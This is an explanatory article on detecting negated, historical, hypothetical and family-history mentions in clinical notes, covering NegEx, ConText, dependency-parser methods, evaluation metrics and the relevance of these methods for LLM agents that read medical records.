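# Negation detection in clinical text and what it implies for AI agents acting on medical records

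## What a mention in a medical record says about the patient

Negation detection is the task of deciding whether a patient has a disease or symptom named in a medical note. It is part of clinical natural language processing, which extracts facts from the free text that doctors and nurses write. A note may also name a disease that the patient had years ago, one that could develop in the future, or one that runs in the family, and a program that collects diagnoses from notes has to distinguish these from the illness that brought the patient in. Researchers call this wider task assertion detection.

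A mention is one occurrence in a note of a term for a finding, disease, drug or test. Its assertion status is what the note records about it, for example that the condition is present, that it is absent, or that someone other than the patient has it.

### Why notes name conditions that the patient does not have

Clinicians record some findings as absent because their absence matters to the diagnosis. These are called pertinent negatives. A patient with chest pain, for example, might have acute coronary syndrome (a failing blood supply to the heart), pericarditis (an inflamed sac around the heart), or acid reflux, and the doctor narrows the list partly by what is missing. *Pertinent Positives and Negatives*, a Loyola University Chicago worksheet for medical students, uses this example. It lists a lack of sweating and pain that exertion does not bring on as findings against acute coronary syndrome,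 the lack of a rubbing sound on examination as a finding against pericarditis, and no link between the pain and eating as a finding against reflux. Clinicians mention relatives in the note for a similar reason. The worksheet lists a family history of coronary disease among the findings in favour of acute coronary syndrome.

The next clinician also needs to know which findings were checked for and absent. EyeRounds' *Documenting Pertinent Negatives*, an ophthalmology teaching case, describes a patient who developed a red eye after glaucoma surgery and was sent home from the clinic. Someone had ticked a box for a normal front chamber of the eye but had not written that there were no signs of inflammation and no leak from the wound. The attending physician who later read the record therefore had no evidence of a fuller examination.

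Clinical reports often mention a condition to record that the patient does not have it. In *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports*, Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues ran a simple negation program over 42,160 reports that physicians at one Pittsburgh medical centre dictated in July 2000. Depending on the type of report, the program marked between 39% and 83% of all clinical observations as absent. It marked 98% of mentions of "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) as absent, along with 95% for "fracture" and 85% for "chest pain". Physicians checked 813 of the observations marked absent and agreed with 791, but the study did not measure how many negations the program missed. Radiology reports had the most negation, since radiologists often reassure the doctor who asked for the scan by listing what they did not see.

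A keyword search for "chest pain" in those reports would therefore have turned up mostly mentions of its absence. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues introduced NegEx, an early rule-based negation program, in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (2001). They pointed out that search engines of the time usually discarded words such as "no" before indexing a document. They also observed that databases of coded patient data seldom include pertinent negatives, so many absences are recorded only in the free text.

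### An invented note

The following note is invented, and so is the patient. Later sections return to it by line number.

> 1. Woman, 68. Three days of cough. Short of breath climbing stairs.
> 2. Denies chest pain.
> 3. History of CHF. Takes furosemide.
> 4. Mother had facial swelling on lisinopril.
> 5. Rash with penicillin at age 6. Took amoxicillin two years ago, no reaction.
> 6. Chest X-ray: possible early pneumonia.
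> 7. Potassium 3.8 today. If it falls below 3.5, give potassium chloride 20 mEq by mouth.
> 8. Return if fever develops.

CHF is congestive heart failure. Furosemide drains excess fluid but also tends to lower potassium, which explains the plan in line 7. Lisinopril is a common treatment for heart failure, so it matters whether the patient or someone else had the facial swelling. Amoxicillin is itself a penicillin, and doctors often prescribe it for pneumonia.

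### The assertion statuses

| Status | What the note records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The patient has the condition now | "Three days of cough" |
| Absent | The patient does not have it | "Denies chest pain" |
| Possible | The writer suspects it but has not settled the matter | "possible early pneumonia" |
| Conditional | It occurs only in certain circumstances, such as on exertion or after taking a drug | "Short of breath climbing stairs" |
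| Hypothetical | It may arise in future | "Return if fever develops" |
| Historical | It belongs to the patient's past | "Rash with penicillin at age 6" |
| Someone else's | Another person has or had it | "Mother had facial swelling on lisinopril" |

Six of these come from the 2010 i2b2 task, a competition in which research teams labelled the same hospital notes. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of each. "Historical" comes from separate work. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) describes a program that sorts conditions in emergency department reports into recent, historical and hypothetical.

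The boundaries are partly conventions, and some are odd. A painkiller prescription to take as needed for pain makes "pain" hypothetical in the i2b2 data, although most people with such a prescription presumably have pain. Conditional and hypothetical overlap, and Kocaman and colleagues treated them as a single label in their experiments with large language models. ConText counts a condition as historical if it began at least 14 days before the visit, so "history of CHF" would include heart failure that the patient still has. SNOMED International's *Situation with Explicit Context Modeling*, part of the editorial guide to a coded vocabulary used in health records worldwide, defines a past history as meaning that the disease occurred in this patient at some time and is not necessarily present now. Under either definition, line 3 of the invented note leaves open whether the heart failure is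 over.

A mention can also fit two statuses at once. *A context-blocks model for identifying clinical relationships in patient records* includes an example sentence in which a man denies chest pain, shortness of breath and "dyspnea on exertion" (breathlessness on effort). The first two are labeled absent, but the dyspnea is labeled conditional, so a program that used only the label would attribute to him a symptom he had denied. When two labels fit, the i2b2 rules give one precedence. For instance, a stroke that no relative ever had is labeled as someone else's rather than as absent. ConText avoids the problem by recording three features separately: whether the condition is negated, when it applies, and who has it (the experiencer).

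Some mentions fit none of the seven. Apache's *Overview of Assertion*, documentation for an open-source tool that reads clinical text, includes the example "gave pt a diabetes brochure", where "diabetes" is the brochure's topic and doesn't describe anyone's health.

### Absent, not mentioned and unknown

The invented note records chest pain as absent but does not mention diabetes. A hurried reader or a careless program can easily mistake that omission for a record that the patient does not have diabetes. The doctor may have asked about diabetes and thought the answer not worth writing down, or perhaps nobody asked.

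A finding can also be unknown, meaning that the question came up and nobody could answer it. One emergency report in the ConText study contained the phrase "patient does not know if she has a fever", and ConText marked the fever as negated. The study notes that such cases are hard even for people. Still, a doctor who reads that phrase will take the patient's temperature, but may not after reading "no fever".

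The label "not mentioned" applies only to a whole record, which may contain no mention of a disease. The 2008 i2b2 competition on obesity classified diseases at this level and, according to *Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus*, used the classes present, absent, questionable and unmentioned.

The distinction matters as much in coded records as in free text, because an empty allergy list looks the same whatever the reason it is empty. HL7 publishes FHIR, the standard format for exchanging structured data between health record systems. Its code list *List Empty Reasons* has separate codes for different reasons. "Nil known" means that a clinician found nothing to list after a reasonable investigation; the definition adds that this is "not a default position asserted by a computer system". "Not asked" means that no one has looked. "Unavailable" covers cases such as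 an unconscious patient, and another code covers information withheld for privacy.

Some systems do not pass on all the codes. In Oracle's software for retrieving allergies from its health records, "no known allergies" has its own code, but "not asked" appears only as an empty reply, according to Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints*. If a program receives the empty reply and reports that the patient has no allergies, it makes a clinical statement that no clinician made. Even the code for "no known food allergy" is slightly stronger than the phrase itself, because SNOMED International's *Clinical Findings with Explicit Context* represents the phrase as a food allergy that is known to be absent.

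If a finding is recorded as present, any broader finding that includes it is present too, but if it is recorded as absent, only that finding and its more specific kinds are ruled out. The SNOMED editorial guide uses headache as its example. A patient with a headache has pain, but a patient with no headache may have pain elsewhere. "No headache" does exclude every kind of headache, such as one at the back of the head. Similarly, line 2 of the invented note excludes crushing chest pain but not abdominal pain.

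### Default status

Clinicians use words such as "denies", "possible" and "mother" to mark a condition as absent, uncertain or someone else's, but they rarely mark one as present. "Three days of cough", for example, does not state that the cough is real, current and the patient's own. Every system therefore needs a default status to assign when it finds no reason to assign another. ConText assumes that each condition is affirmed, recent and the patient's unless a relevant word indicates otherwise. In SNOMED CT, a coded vocabulary, a disease code recorded without further context likewise means that the patient has the disease now, and a procedure code means that someone completed the procedure on this patient.

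Treating a mentioned condition as affirmed by default reflects how people write more than how often patients are ill. In the 90 emergency reports on which Chapman, Chu and Dowling tested ConText, a physician marked 773 of 1,620 conditions as negated, nearly half, yet affirmed was still the right default.

By default, a program that overlooks a cue labels the mention as a current illness of the patient. Clark, Aberdeen and colleagues, who entered the 2010 i2b2 task for the research organisation MITRE, counted such errors by their own system in *Determining Assertion Status for Medical Problems in Clinical Records*. Of the system's 1,219 errors, 70.4% were conditions with some other status that it had labelled present. Only 8% were confusions between two statuses other than present. In the invented note, errors of the first kind would attribute to the patient a fever and her mother's reaction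 to lisinopril.

### What an LLM agent does with a record

The consequences of such an error depend on how the record is used next, and software increasingly takes that next step. An LLM agent is a large language model that reads records and acts through software tools. In the test environment of *PhysicianBench* (2026), an agent can request a patient's problem list, laboratory results and clinical notes through FHIR, and can create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to the patient. Agents broadly use records to summarise, place orders and give warnings. Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to adopt a summarising tool for office visits from Epic, a maker of health record software. Hughes (2026), in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*, reports that the tool draws insights from patient records. In one ordering task from *MedAgentBench* (2025), the agent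 has to check a patient's latest potassium level and order a replacement dose if the level is below a threshold, much as in line 7. To give warnings, an agent compares a proposed drug with the patient's allergies and diseases. Allergy lists exist largely for this purpose, and HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance* describes them as a safety tool that informs clinicians' decisions when they order medicines.

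These tools are spreading beyond the record system. Clinicians can now query a patient's chart from a chatbot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). Landi (2026) reports in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that Epic's agents can carry out tasks in other companies' software. A clinician who reads a wrong summary can check it against the note, but a wrong order may be on its way to the pharmacy before anyone checks.

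### Measuring how well a system reads status

Researchers test a system by comparing its labels with those that people, usually physicians, have given to the same mentions. They score one status at a time. For the status "possible", precision is the share of the system's "possible" labels that are right, and recall is the share of the truly possible conditions that the system finds. Medical papers often call these positive predictive value and sensitivity. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

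F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. A system therefore cannot get a high F1 by applying a label too sparingly or too freely.

Suppose that an invented system reads 100 mentions, of which 90 are present and 10 are possible.

| | Truly present | Truly possible |
|---|---|---|
| System's label: present | 88 | 6 |
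| System's label: possible | 2 | 4 |

The system used the label "possible" six times and was right four times, so its precision is 4/6, or 0.67. It found four of the ten conditions that should have been labeled "possible", so its recall is 0.40. Together these give an F1 of 0.50. For "present", precision is 0.94, recall is 0.98 and F1 is 0.96.

There are two ways to turn these into one score. Micro averaging pools all the mentions and counts them equally. When every mention receives exactly one label, the micro average is the share of labels that are right, here 92 out of 100, or 0.92. Macro averaging takes the mean of the F1 scores, (0.96 + 0.50)/2, or 0.73, so it gives the rare status as much weight as the common one.

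Real results show a similar, slightly smaller gap. Clark and colleagues reported a micro-averaged F1 of 0.934 for their i2b2 entry. The plain mean of its six class F1 scores is about 0.78, because the system scored well on present (0.96) and absent (0.94) but poorly on possible (0.63) and conditional (0.42). It recognised 49 of the 171 conditional mentions.

Accuracy is almost meaningless when a status is very rare. In the ConText test, eight of the 1,620 conditions belonged to someone other than the patient. A program that assigned every condition to the patient would have been right 99.5% of the time, but its recall for relatives' illnesses would have been zero.

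## Finding negated terms with word lists and rules

A program can recognise many absent conditions by looking for a word such as "no" or "denies" near the name of the condition. Words and phrases that change a mention's assertion status are called cues. It is harder to determine a cue's scope, which is the stretch of text it applies to. Chapman and colleagues give the example "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia", where "no" rules out infiltrates (cloudy patches on the lung) but not sinus tachycardia (a fast heartbeat).

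Mutalik, Deshpande and Nadkarni published Negfinder, one of the first programs for this problem, in 2001. It uses tools that programmers normally use to build compilers. A scanner marks the cues in a sentence. A parser then reads the sentence word by word, looking one word ahead, and groups each cue with the terms it negates. According to *The BioScope corpus*, a paper on a collection of texts labelled for negation, this works reliably when the term is close to the cue. In its own test, Negfinder found 95.7% of the negated terms (its recall) and correctly left 91.8% of the other terms unmarked (its specificity).

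Negfinder needed special rules for particular cues and sentence structures, and other developers could not easily add it to existing software. Chapman and colleagues wrote NegEx so that programmers could add it to their systems quickly.

### How NegEx works

NegEx uses 35 phrases and two search patterns. It processes a report as follows.

1. Split the report into sentences and delete the punctuation. NegEx handles each sentence separately.
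2. Index the terms. The program searches for names of findings and diseases from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large catalogue of medical vocabulary, and replaces each with a code. It prefers the longest match, so "nonspecific viral rash" becomes one term and "rash" is not indexed separately.
3. Skip the pseudo-cues. These are phrases that contain a cue but do not make the condition absent. "Gram negative" describes a type of bacteria, for instance, and a disease that a doctor has "not ruled out" is still possible.
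4. Look for a cue before a term, as in "denies chest pain". If at most five words or indexed terms stand between them, label the term absent.
5. Look for a cue after a term, as in "aspiration pneumonia is unlikely", with the same limit of five.

By default, NegEx treats any term that matches neither pattern as not negated. In the invented note, it would label the chest pain in line 2 absent. It would treat the fever in "Return if fever develops" as not negated, because the sentence contains no negation cue. ConText, a later extension of NegEx, handles hypothetical mentions like this one.

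The table shows these steps applied to two phrases from the NegEx paper. Cyanosis is a bluish tint to the skin, clubbing is a thickening of the fingertips, and edema is swelling caused by fluid. Square brackets mark the indexed terms.

| Step | "no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema" | "no cyanosis and positive edema" |
|---|---|---|
| Text after steps 1 and 2 | no [cyanosis] clubbing or [edema] | no [cyanosis] and positive [edema] |
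| Pseudo-cues | none | none |
| Items between "no" and cyanosis | 0 | 0 |
| Items between "no" and edema | 3 | 3 |
| NegEx's label for edema | absent | absent |
| What the doctor meant | absent | present |

The first result is right, although NegEx assigns no status to clubbing, which was not among its indexed terms. The second is wrong. In both phrases, three items separate "no" from "edema", so no limit could make both labels right. With a limit of two, NegEx would correctly avoid negating "edema" in the second phrase but would fail to negate it in the first. NegEx mislabels the chest X-ray sentence for the same reason, since only four items separate "no" from "sinus tachycardia".

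Later versions of NegEx added termination terms, which are words such as "but" that end a cue's scope early. "And" is much less useful for this purpose because doctors use it both to start a new statement and to join two absent findings.

### Testing NegEx on discharge summaries

Chapman and colleagues tested NegEx on 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries, the reports that hospital doctors write when a patient leaves. The summaries came from two intensive care units in Pittsburgh. The sentences contained 1,235 terms for findings and diseases, and three physicians, one of them an author of the paper, labelled each term as present, absent or ambiguous at the current visit. Pairs of physicians read 200 of the sentences and disagreed about one term.

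For comparison, the researchers ran a simpler program that their university had used for two years to find patients for studies. This baseline had six negation phrases and labelled as absent every term between one of those phrases and the end of the sentence. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | NegEx | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Terms labelled absent | 316 | 418 |
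| Of these, correct | 267 | 286 |
| Precision | 84.5% | 68.4% |
| Specificity | 94.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, as published | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Recall over all 343 absent terms | 77.8% | 83.4% |

The published figures overstate the difference in recall between NegEx and the baseline. NegEx's figure covers all 343 absent terms, but the baseline's leaves out 19 that appeared in sentences without any NegEx phrase. Neither program found those 19, and counting them as misses for both shrinks the difference from about ten percentage points to under six.

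NegEx made 19 fewer correct negations than the baseline and 83 fewer wrong ones, mainly because of how much text each negation cue covers. A cue that applies through the end of the sentence covers every item in a long list of absent symptoms, but also anything that follows the list. Whether fewer wrong negations are worth the loss of some correct ones depends on how the results are used. A missed negation records an illness that the doctor had ruled out, while a wrong negation marks an illness the patient has as absent, so a program searching for patients who need follow-up may miss that patient.

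The researchers' choice of sentences also affects the figures. They picked 500 that contained a NegEx phrase or a similar one, and 500 without a NegEx phrase. The physicians judged 324 of 604 terms absent in the first group, but only 19 of 631 in the second. This mix doesn't affect precision, because NegEx never labels a term absent without one of its phrases, but it does affect recall. If only one sentence in five contained a negation phrase, the same error rates in each group would give a recall of about 67% and a specificity of about 98%.

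### Where the errors came from

NegEx labelled 49 terms absent that the physicians had not. The published figures for each cue show which ones were responsible.

| Cue | Terms labelled absent | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| no | 157 | 12 |
| without | 42 | 5 |
| no evidence of | 37 | 2 |
| not | 24 | 10 |
| versus | 16 | 16 |
| denied | 10 | 1 |
| negative for | 10 | 2 |
| doubt | 2 | 1 |
| Seven other cues | 18 | 0 |

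Chapman and colleagues had mistaken "versus" for a negation term when they compiled the list from other reports. It was wrong every time and caused a third of these errors. A doctor who writes "pneumonia versus bronchitis" is undecided between two diagnoses and has ruled out neither. Without "versus" on the list, precision would have been 89%.

"Not" is harder to fix because it often negates something other than the medical condition. In "This is not the source of the infection," it negates the source, and the patient still has the infection. Sentence structure doesn't always help either. "We did not treat the infection" and "We did not detect an infection" have nearly the same grammar, but only the second means that there was no infection. In the 42,160 Pittsburgh reports described earlier, Chapman and colleagues found that "not" had a precision of 63%, the lowest of any cue they checked.

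Another error arose because NegEx gives one label to all occurrences of a term in a sentence. In one sentence, a patient "was placed under neutropenic precautions" (for a shortage of a type of white blood cell) and two days later was "no longer neutropenic". NegEx labelled both mentions as absent, so its output omitted the earlier neutropenia.

NegEx also missed 76 absent terms, for several reasons:

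- **Long lists.** Every listed term uses up one of the five places, so the seventh item after a cue is always out of reach.
- **Long descriptions.** In "no signs or symptoms of reoccurrence of his GI bleeding", eight words separate "no" from "bleeding".
- **Missing cues.** The list did not include "unremarkable for", as in an X-ray "unremarkable for pneumonia".
- **Cues on the wrong list.** The researchers had classed "no further" and "without further" as pseudo-cues, but the physicians usually took "no further bleeding" to mean that the bleeding was absent. This caused most of the 20 misses for bleeding and seizures.
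- **Absence by implication.** Seven misses involved hepatitis, in sentences such as "She received a Hepatitis vaccine". The physicians inferred that the patient did not have hepatitis. No cue in the sentence states it, and a longer word list would not help.

Some apparent errors depend on the definition of "absent". NegEx's precision was 84.5% in the discharge summary test and 97% in the later study of 42,160 reports, but the two figures are not directly comparable. In the discharge summary test, physicians labelled a condition absent only if the doctor explicitly described it that way. In the later study, they also counted a disease from the patient's past, or one that might arise in future, as absent at the current visit. A phrase such as "no history of previous CVA" (a stroke) could therefore count as an error in the first study and as correct in the second. The later study also used a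 longer list of cues and drew its sample from the most common ones.

### The long tail of cues

A few cues account for most negations. In Chapman and colleagues' test of NegEx, "no", "without" and "no evidence of" accounted for 82% of the correct negations, while ten of its other phrases never occurred. In the larger collection of reports, 60 different phrases marked something as absent, but seven of them accounted for 90% of the cases, and "no" alone for about half. *Negated bio-events*, a paper on negation in biomedical research articles, reports that Negfinder's developers identified more than 60 cues in 40 documents, of which "no", "denies" or "denied", "not" and "without" made up almost 93% of all negations.

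A short list of cues therefore lets a new system catch most negations after an afternoon or so of work, and each later addition helps less. Rare cues are also harder to judge. "Doubt" appeared twice in 1,000 sentences and correctly marked a negation in one of them, which is too little evidence to keep it or drop it. One bad cue can also cancel the gains from many good ones. The seven cues with no errors together added 18 correct negations, while "versus" added 16 wrong ones.

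The useful cues also vary with the type of document. In the Pittsburgh emergency department reports, "denies" triggered 21% of negations. It never appeared as a cue in the reports of radiologists, who describe images and do not interview the patient. "No evidence" accounted for 27% of negations in chest X-ray reports and 3% in emergency reports. Only 41 of the 60 phrases turned up in radiology. A list built from one department's notes will probably miss cues in another's, even within the same hospital.

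*BioN∅T*, a paper on a searchable database of negated sentences, reports that NegEx's list grew to 272 rules in a later version, which had 95.9% recall and 93.3% precision. The added rules may not be the only reason for the higher scores, because later versions also dropped the fixed five-word limit and let a cue reach to the end of the sentence unless the user set a limit.

### Using grammar to set the scope

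Adding cues to NegEx's list cannot fix its error on "no cyanosis and positive edema", because "no" is already on the list. Several groups therefore used grammar instead of a word count to decide which terms a cue negates. Huang and Lowe (2007) combined word patterns with a parser that divides sentences into phrases. Their program found 287 of 310 negated noun phrases in 120 radiology reports and wrongly marked four others as negated, according to the abstract on Stanford Health Care's website.

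Most later systems use a dependency parser, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "There was no evidence of edema", both "no" and "of" depend on "evidence", and "edema" depends on "of". The chain of links from the cue to the condition, here no–evidence–of–edema, is a dependency path. A developer can write a rule that labels a condition absent whenever its path to "no" follows this pattern, no matter how many other words the sentence contains.

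Sohn, Wu and Chute tested this idea in *Dependency Parser-based Negation Detection in Clinical Narratives* (2012), using a program called DepNeg. They wrote 12 patterns after studying 41 sentences. One pattern covers verbs such as "denies", and another covers prepositions such as "without". An extra rule extends each pattern to all the items in a list. They compared DepNeg with the existing negation program in cTAKES, the Mayo Clinic's open-source software for reading clinical notes. The older program searched for cues within seven words on either side of a term. Both programs used the same cues, but only the older one had pseudo-cues.

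On 160 Mayo notes, wrong negations fell from 34 to 6, but missed negations rose from 47 to 61. DepNeg correctly did not mark "neurologic disorder" as negated in "her pain is not due to an underlying neurologic disorder". It also caught the last items in a list of 13 symptoms that a patient denied. Some of its misses came from parser errors. In "She denies any blood in the stool", the parser attached "in the stool" to "denies", so DepNeg missed a negation that the older program found. Other misses came from constructions that no pattern covered, such as "no complaints worrisome for" cancer. There are many such rare constructions, so grammar patterns have the same problem that word lists have with rare phrases.

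In *DEEPEN* (2015), Mehrabi, Krishnan and colleagues used grammar only to check the terms that NegEx had labelled absent. They were searching hospital records for patients with pancreatic cysts, and NegEx caused them to miss some. For example, it labelled the cysts absent in a scan report that found "no significant interval change" in two large ones. For each term labelled absent, DEEPEN follows the grammatical links outward from the negation cue for three steps. In "No evidence of pancreatic duct dilatation", the steps lead from "no" to "evidence", then "of", then "dilatation", so DEEPEN keeps the label. If the steps do not reach the term, DEEPEN changes the label to present, except in particular constructions that have special rules.

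DEEPEN cut wrong negations from 40 to 15 on reports from the Indianapolis hospital for which the group had developed it. It also reduced them on Mayo Clinic notes, but recall for disorders dropped from 93% to 74%. Many of the misses were in lists such as "No associated shortness-of-breath, nausea, vomiting, diaphoresis, or light-headedness", where DEEPEN changed all five symptoms back to present. NegEx's crude word count handles such lists well if they are short enough.

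In *NegBio*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2017) wrote dependency rules for radiology reports, including rules for uncertain findings. Without any such rules, a program that extracted every finding it recognised in one public collection of chest X-ray reports had a precision of 13.8%, so about six of every seven findings it returned were wrong. Adding NegEx raised precision to 77.2%, and NegBio raised it to 89.8%, with almost no change in recall. They also tested how well each program recognised negation itself, and the table gives those results alongside the two earlier comparisons.

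| Test | Word-based rules: precision / recall | Grammar-based rules: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues: Mayo notes | 84.6% / 79.9% | 96.6% / 73.9% |
| Mehrabi and colleagues: pancreatic cysts, Indianapolis | 91.3% / 95.4% | 96.6% / 96.3% |
| Mehrabi and colleagues: disorders, Mayo | 78.5% / 93.1% | 89.2% / 73.8% |
| Mehrabi and colleagues: signs and symptoms, Mayo | 85.0% / 91.9% | 91.3% / 77.2% |
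| Peng and colleagues: radiology reports | 70.6% / 98.7% | 96.1% / 95.7% |
| Peng and colleagues: general clinical notes | 95.1% / 91.2% | 98.4% / 88.6% |

Precision rose in every test and recall fell in all but one, as one would expect of a stricter rule. NegEx only needs a cue near the finding, whereas a dependency rule needs a cue, a correct parse and a pattern that someone has written. Clinical notes are harder to parse correctly because doctors often leave out verbs. Peng and colleagues found that their parser had trouble with phrases like "No definite pleural effusion seen". NegBio also had no rule for double negatives such as "cannot exclude", which leave a finding possible.

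Rules based on grammar may also fail on "no cyanosis and positive edema", the example NegEx got wrong. The two conditions are grammatically a pair, so DepNeg's rule for lists would probably label both absent. DEEPEN splits sentences at "and", so it would correctly label the edema present. But in "no cyanosis and edema", the same split would separate the edema from "no", and DEEPEN would wrongly label it present.

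One response is to use grammar more loosely. In *A fast, accurate, and generalisable heuristic-based negation detection algorithm for clinical text*, Slater, Bradlow and colleagues (2021) dropped the patterns and counted grammatical links instead of words. Their program, Komenti, labels a term absent if it finds a cue within four links on the way from the term to the root of the sentence. They compared it with NegEx and other programs on two new sets of sentences. Komenti had a higher F1 than NegEx on intensive care notes (0.87 to 0.77), but NegEx did better on letters about heart patients (0.92 to 0.89). NegBio scored only 0.67 on the letters and took about 24 minutes to process roughly a thousand terms, while NegEx took one second. Slater and colleagues think a major reason many clinical systems still use NegEx by default is that grammatical rules don't carry over to new text. The newer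 *D-Neg*, by Hammerla, Lücking and colleagues, replaces handwritten rules with a neural network that takes dependency structure as input and learns from labelled examples.

Rules based on word distance or grammar fail on some sentences. Slater and colleagues compare a patient who has "no signs of" hypertension with one who has "no treatment for" it. The cue, its distance from the disease term and the dependency path are the same in both, but the second patient most likely has hypertension. To label both correctly, a program must distinguish evidence of a disease, such as signs, from a response to it, such as treatment. A developer could add a rule for each such noun, which would require another long list, or train a classifier on examples.

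## Telling past, possible future and family conditions apart

Negation rules alone cannot handle the possible fever in line 8 of the invented note or the mother's facial swelling in line 4. Chapman and colleagues wrote ConText in 2007 for mentions like these. They had noticed that emergency physicians mark past illnesses, possible future ones and relatives' illnesses much as they mark absent ones, with a cue near the name of the condition. So they kept NegEx's procedure and added more word lists.

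They needed ConText for SySTR, a surveillance program that searches emergency reports for patients with a new illness of the lungs or lower airways. SySTR looks for 55 conditions, such as cough, wheezing and pneumonia. Other developers have since used ConText well beyond SySTR. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit*, which describes software for COVID-19 research, calls it "widely adopted".

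### One procedure, several word lists

By default, ConText marks a condition as affirmed, recent and the patient's own. Each departure from these defaults has its own cues, pseudo-cues and termination terms, and the table gives examples.

| New label | Cues | Pseudo-cues | Termination terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | no, denies, without | gram negative, no increase | but, however, although |
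| Historical | history, previous, a duration of 14 days or more | family history, history of present illness | presenting, complains, today |
| Hypothetical | if, return, as needed | if negative | because, since, her |
| Someone else's | mother, father, aunt | none listed | which, patient, presents |

ConText drops the five-word limit and normally lets a cue's scope run to the end of the sentence, which makes termination terms much more important. Many of these terms signal that the writer has turned to the patient or to the current visit. In "Mother has CHF and patient presents with chest pain", the word "patient" ends the scope of "mother", so ConText attributes the heart failure to the mother and the chest pain to the patient. A few cues are exceptions to the default scope, such as "previous", which covers only the next term, and the heading "Past Medical History", which covers the whole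 section beneath it.

Chapman and colleagues show how ConText works with the example sentence "History of COPD, presenting with shortness of breath." COPD, or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, is a long-term lung disease.

1. Give both conditions the default status.
2. Find the cue "history" and check that it is not part of a pseudo-cue such as "family history".
3. Extend its scope to the end of the sentence, which takes in both conditions.
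4. Look for a termination term within that scope. "Presenting" is one, so end the scope just before it.
5. Label the conditions still in scope. COPD becomes historical, and shortness of breath stays recent.

Without step 4, ConText would have labeled the symptom that brought the patient to hospital as past. The label for COPD is correct by ConText's definition because the disease began long before the visit, but the patient almost certainly still has it.

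### The test on emergency reports

Chapman and colleagues tested ConText on 90 emergency reports, all for patients with respiratory diagnoses. The table gives the results for the 1,620 mentions in those reports.

| Label | True cases | Found | Wrongly applied | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | 773 | 750 | 23 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Historical | 98 | 66 | 23 | 67.4% | 74.2% |
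| Hypothetical | 40 | 33 | 2 | 82.5% | 94.3% |
| Someone else's | 8 | 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 100% |

ConText's negation scores are far above those NegEx achieved on discharge summaries, although the cues were the same. Part of the gain came from an easier task. ConText was applied to 55 conditions, whereas NegEx was applied to a whole catalogue of diseases and findings. SySTR also resolved some cases before ConText ran. For instance, it turned "afebrile" into a negated fever and a pulse of 75 into a negated tachycardia. ConText's longer scope may have helped too, but Chapman and colleagues did not test it separately.

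Most of the missed hypothetical conditions came from scopes that ended too early. In one report, a patient was told to return to the emergency department if she had chest discomfort "which was discussed with her, shortness of breath, and peripheral edema". All three symptoms are reasons to return, but "her" is on the list of termination terms, so the scope of "return" ended there and ConText left the shortness of breath and the edema as current symptoms. ConText doesn't parse grammar, so it can't identify "which was discussed with her" as an aside about the chest discomfort. Removing "her" from the list would make other scopes extend too far.

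Two of the four relatives' conditions that ConText missed followed the phrase "family history". ConText used that phrase only as a pseudo-cue for historical conditions, to stop the word "history" from taking effect. The phrase was not on the list of cues for other people, so a disease introduced by it kept every default value, and ConText recorded it as a current illness of the patient. Adding the phrase is easy, but Chapman and colleagues thought another miss was harder to fix. In that case, a report mentioned the type of bronchitis "currently being seen in the community", with no relative or other person in the sentence. Eight cases are too few to measure recall precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 78%.

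One physician with 30 years of experience supplied the reference labels. Earlier work had shown that a single physician overlooks conditions, so he compared his labels with SySTR's output and revised them where he thought he had been wrong, adding 82 conditions. This review could have made his labels more similar to ConText's, though most of his revisions concerned which conditions were in the text, not their status. He could also use the entire report to decide whether a condition was historical, whereas ConText mostly works within one sentence.

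### Other kinds of report, and Dutch

In 2009 Henk Harkema, working with Chapman and colleagues, tested ConText on six types of report, including discharge summaries, radiology reports and surgical pathology reports. *Analyzing Patient Records to Establish If and When a Patient Suffered from* (Cogley, Stokes and colleagues, 2012) reports that F1 on the newly added types ranged from 0.75 to 0.95 for negation and from 0.76 to 0.96 for hypothetical conditions. ConText again did worse on historical conditions, with 76% recall and 75% precision across report types, according to *Distinguishing Historical from Current Problems in Clinical Reports* (Mowery, Harkema and colleagues, 2009). Illnesses in people other than the patient were too rare in the reports to support a conclusion.

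Cogley and colleagues then tested ConText on 120 history and physical examination reports, a type of document in which past and family illnesses are common. About half of the patients' conditions in these reports were historical. ConText found 61% of them with a precision of 80%, for an F1 of 0.69. Labelling every condition historical would have scored slightly higher, at 0.71. ConText was much better at identifying whose condition it was, with an F1 of 0.99. This was easy largely because other people's illnesses rarely appeared outside the section headed "Family History".

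In *ContextD*, Afzal, Pons and colleagues (2014) adapted the program to Dutch and tested it on general practitioners' entries, specialists' letters, radiology reports and discharge letters. The 246 English cues became 509 Dutch ones because many phrases had several equivalents, but only 41 of the 509 had any effect in the test. Dutch notes also needed their own rules. General practitioners often negate a symptom by putting a minus sign after it, as in "fever-", and the word "oma" can mean "grandmother" or be an abbreviation for a middle ear infection.

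Two people labelled the Dutch texts independently, and Afzal and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Status | F1 of ContextD, by document type | Kappa between the two people |
|---|---|---|
| Negated | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| Historical | 0.26 to 0.54 | 0.56 to 0.63 |
| Hypothetical | 0 to 0.44 | 0.46 to 0.57 |
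| The patient's own | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.53 to 0.98 |

The near-perfect scores in the last row mean little, because at least 98% of the conditions in every type of document were the patient's own.

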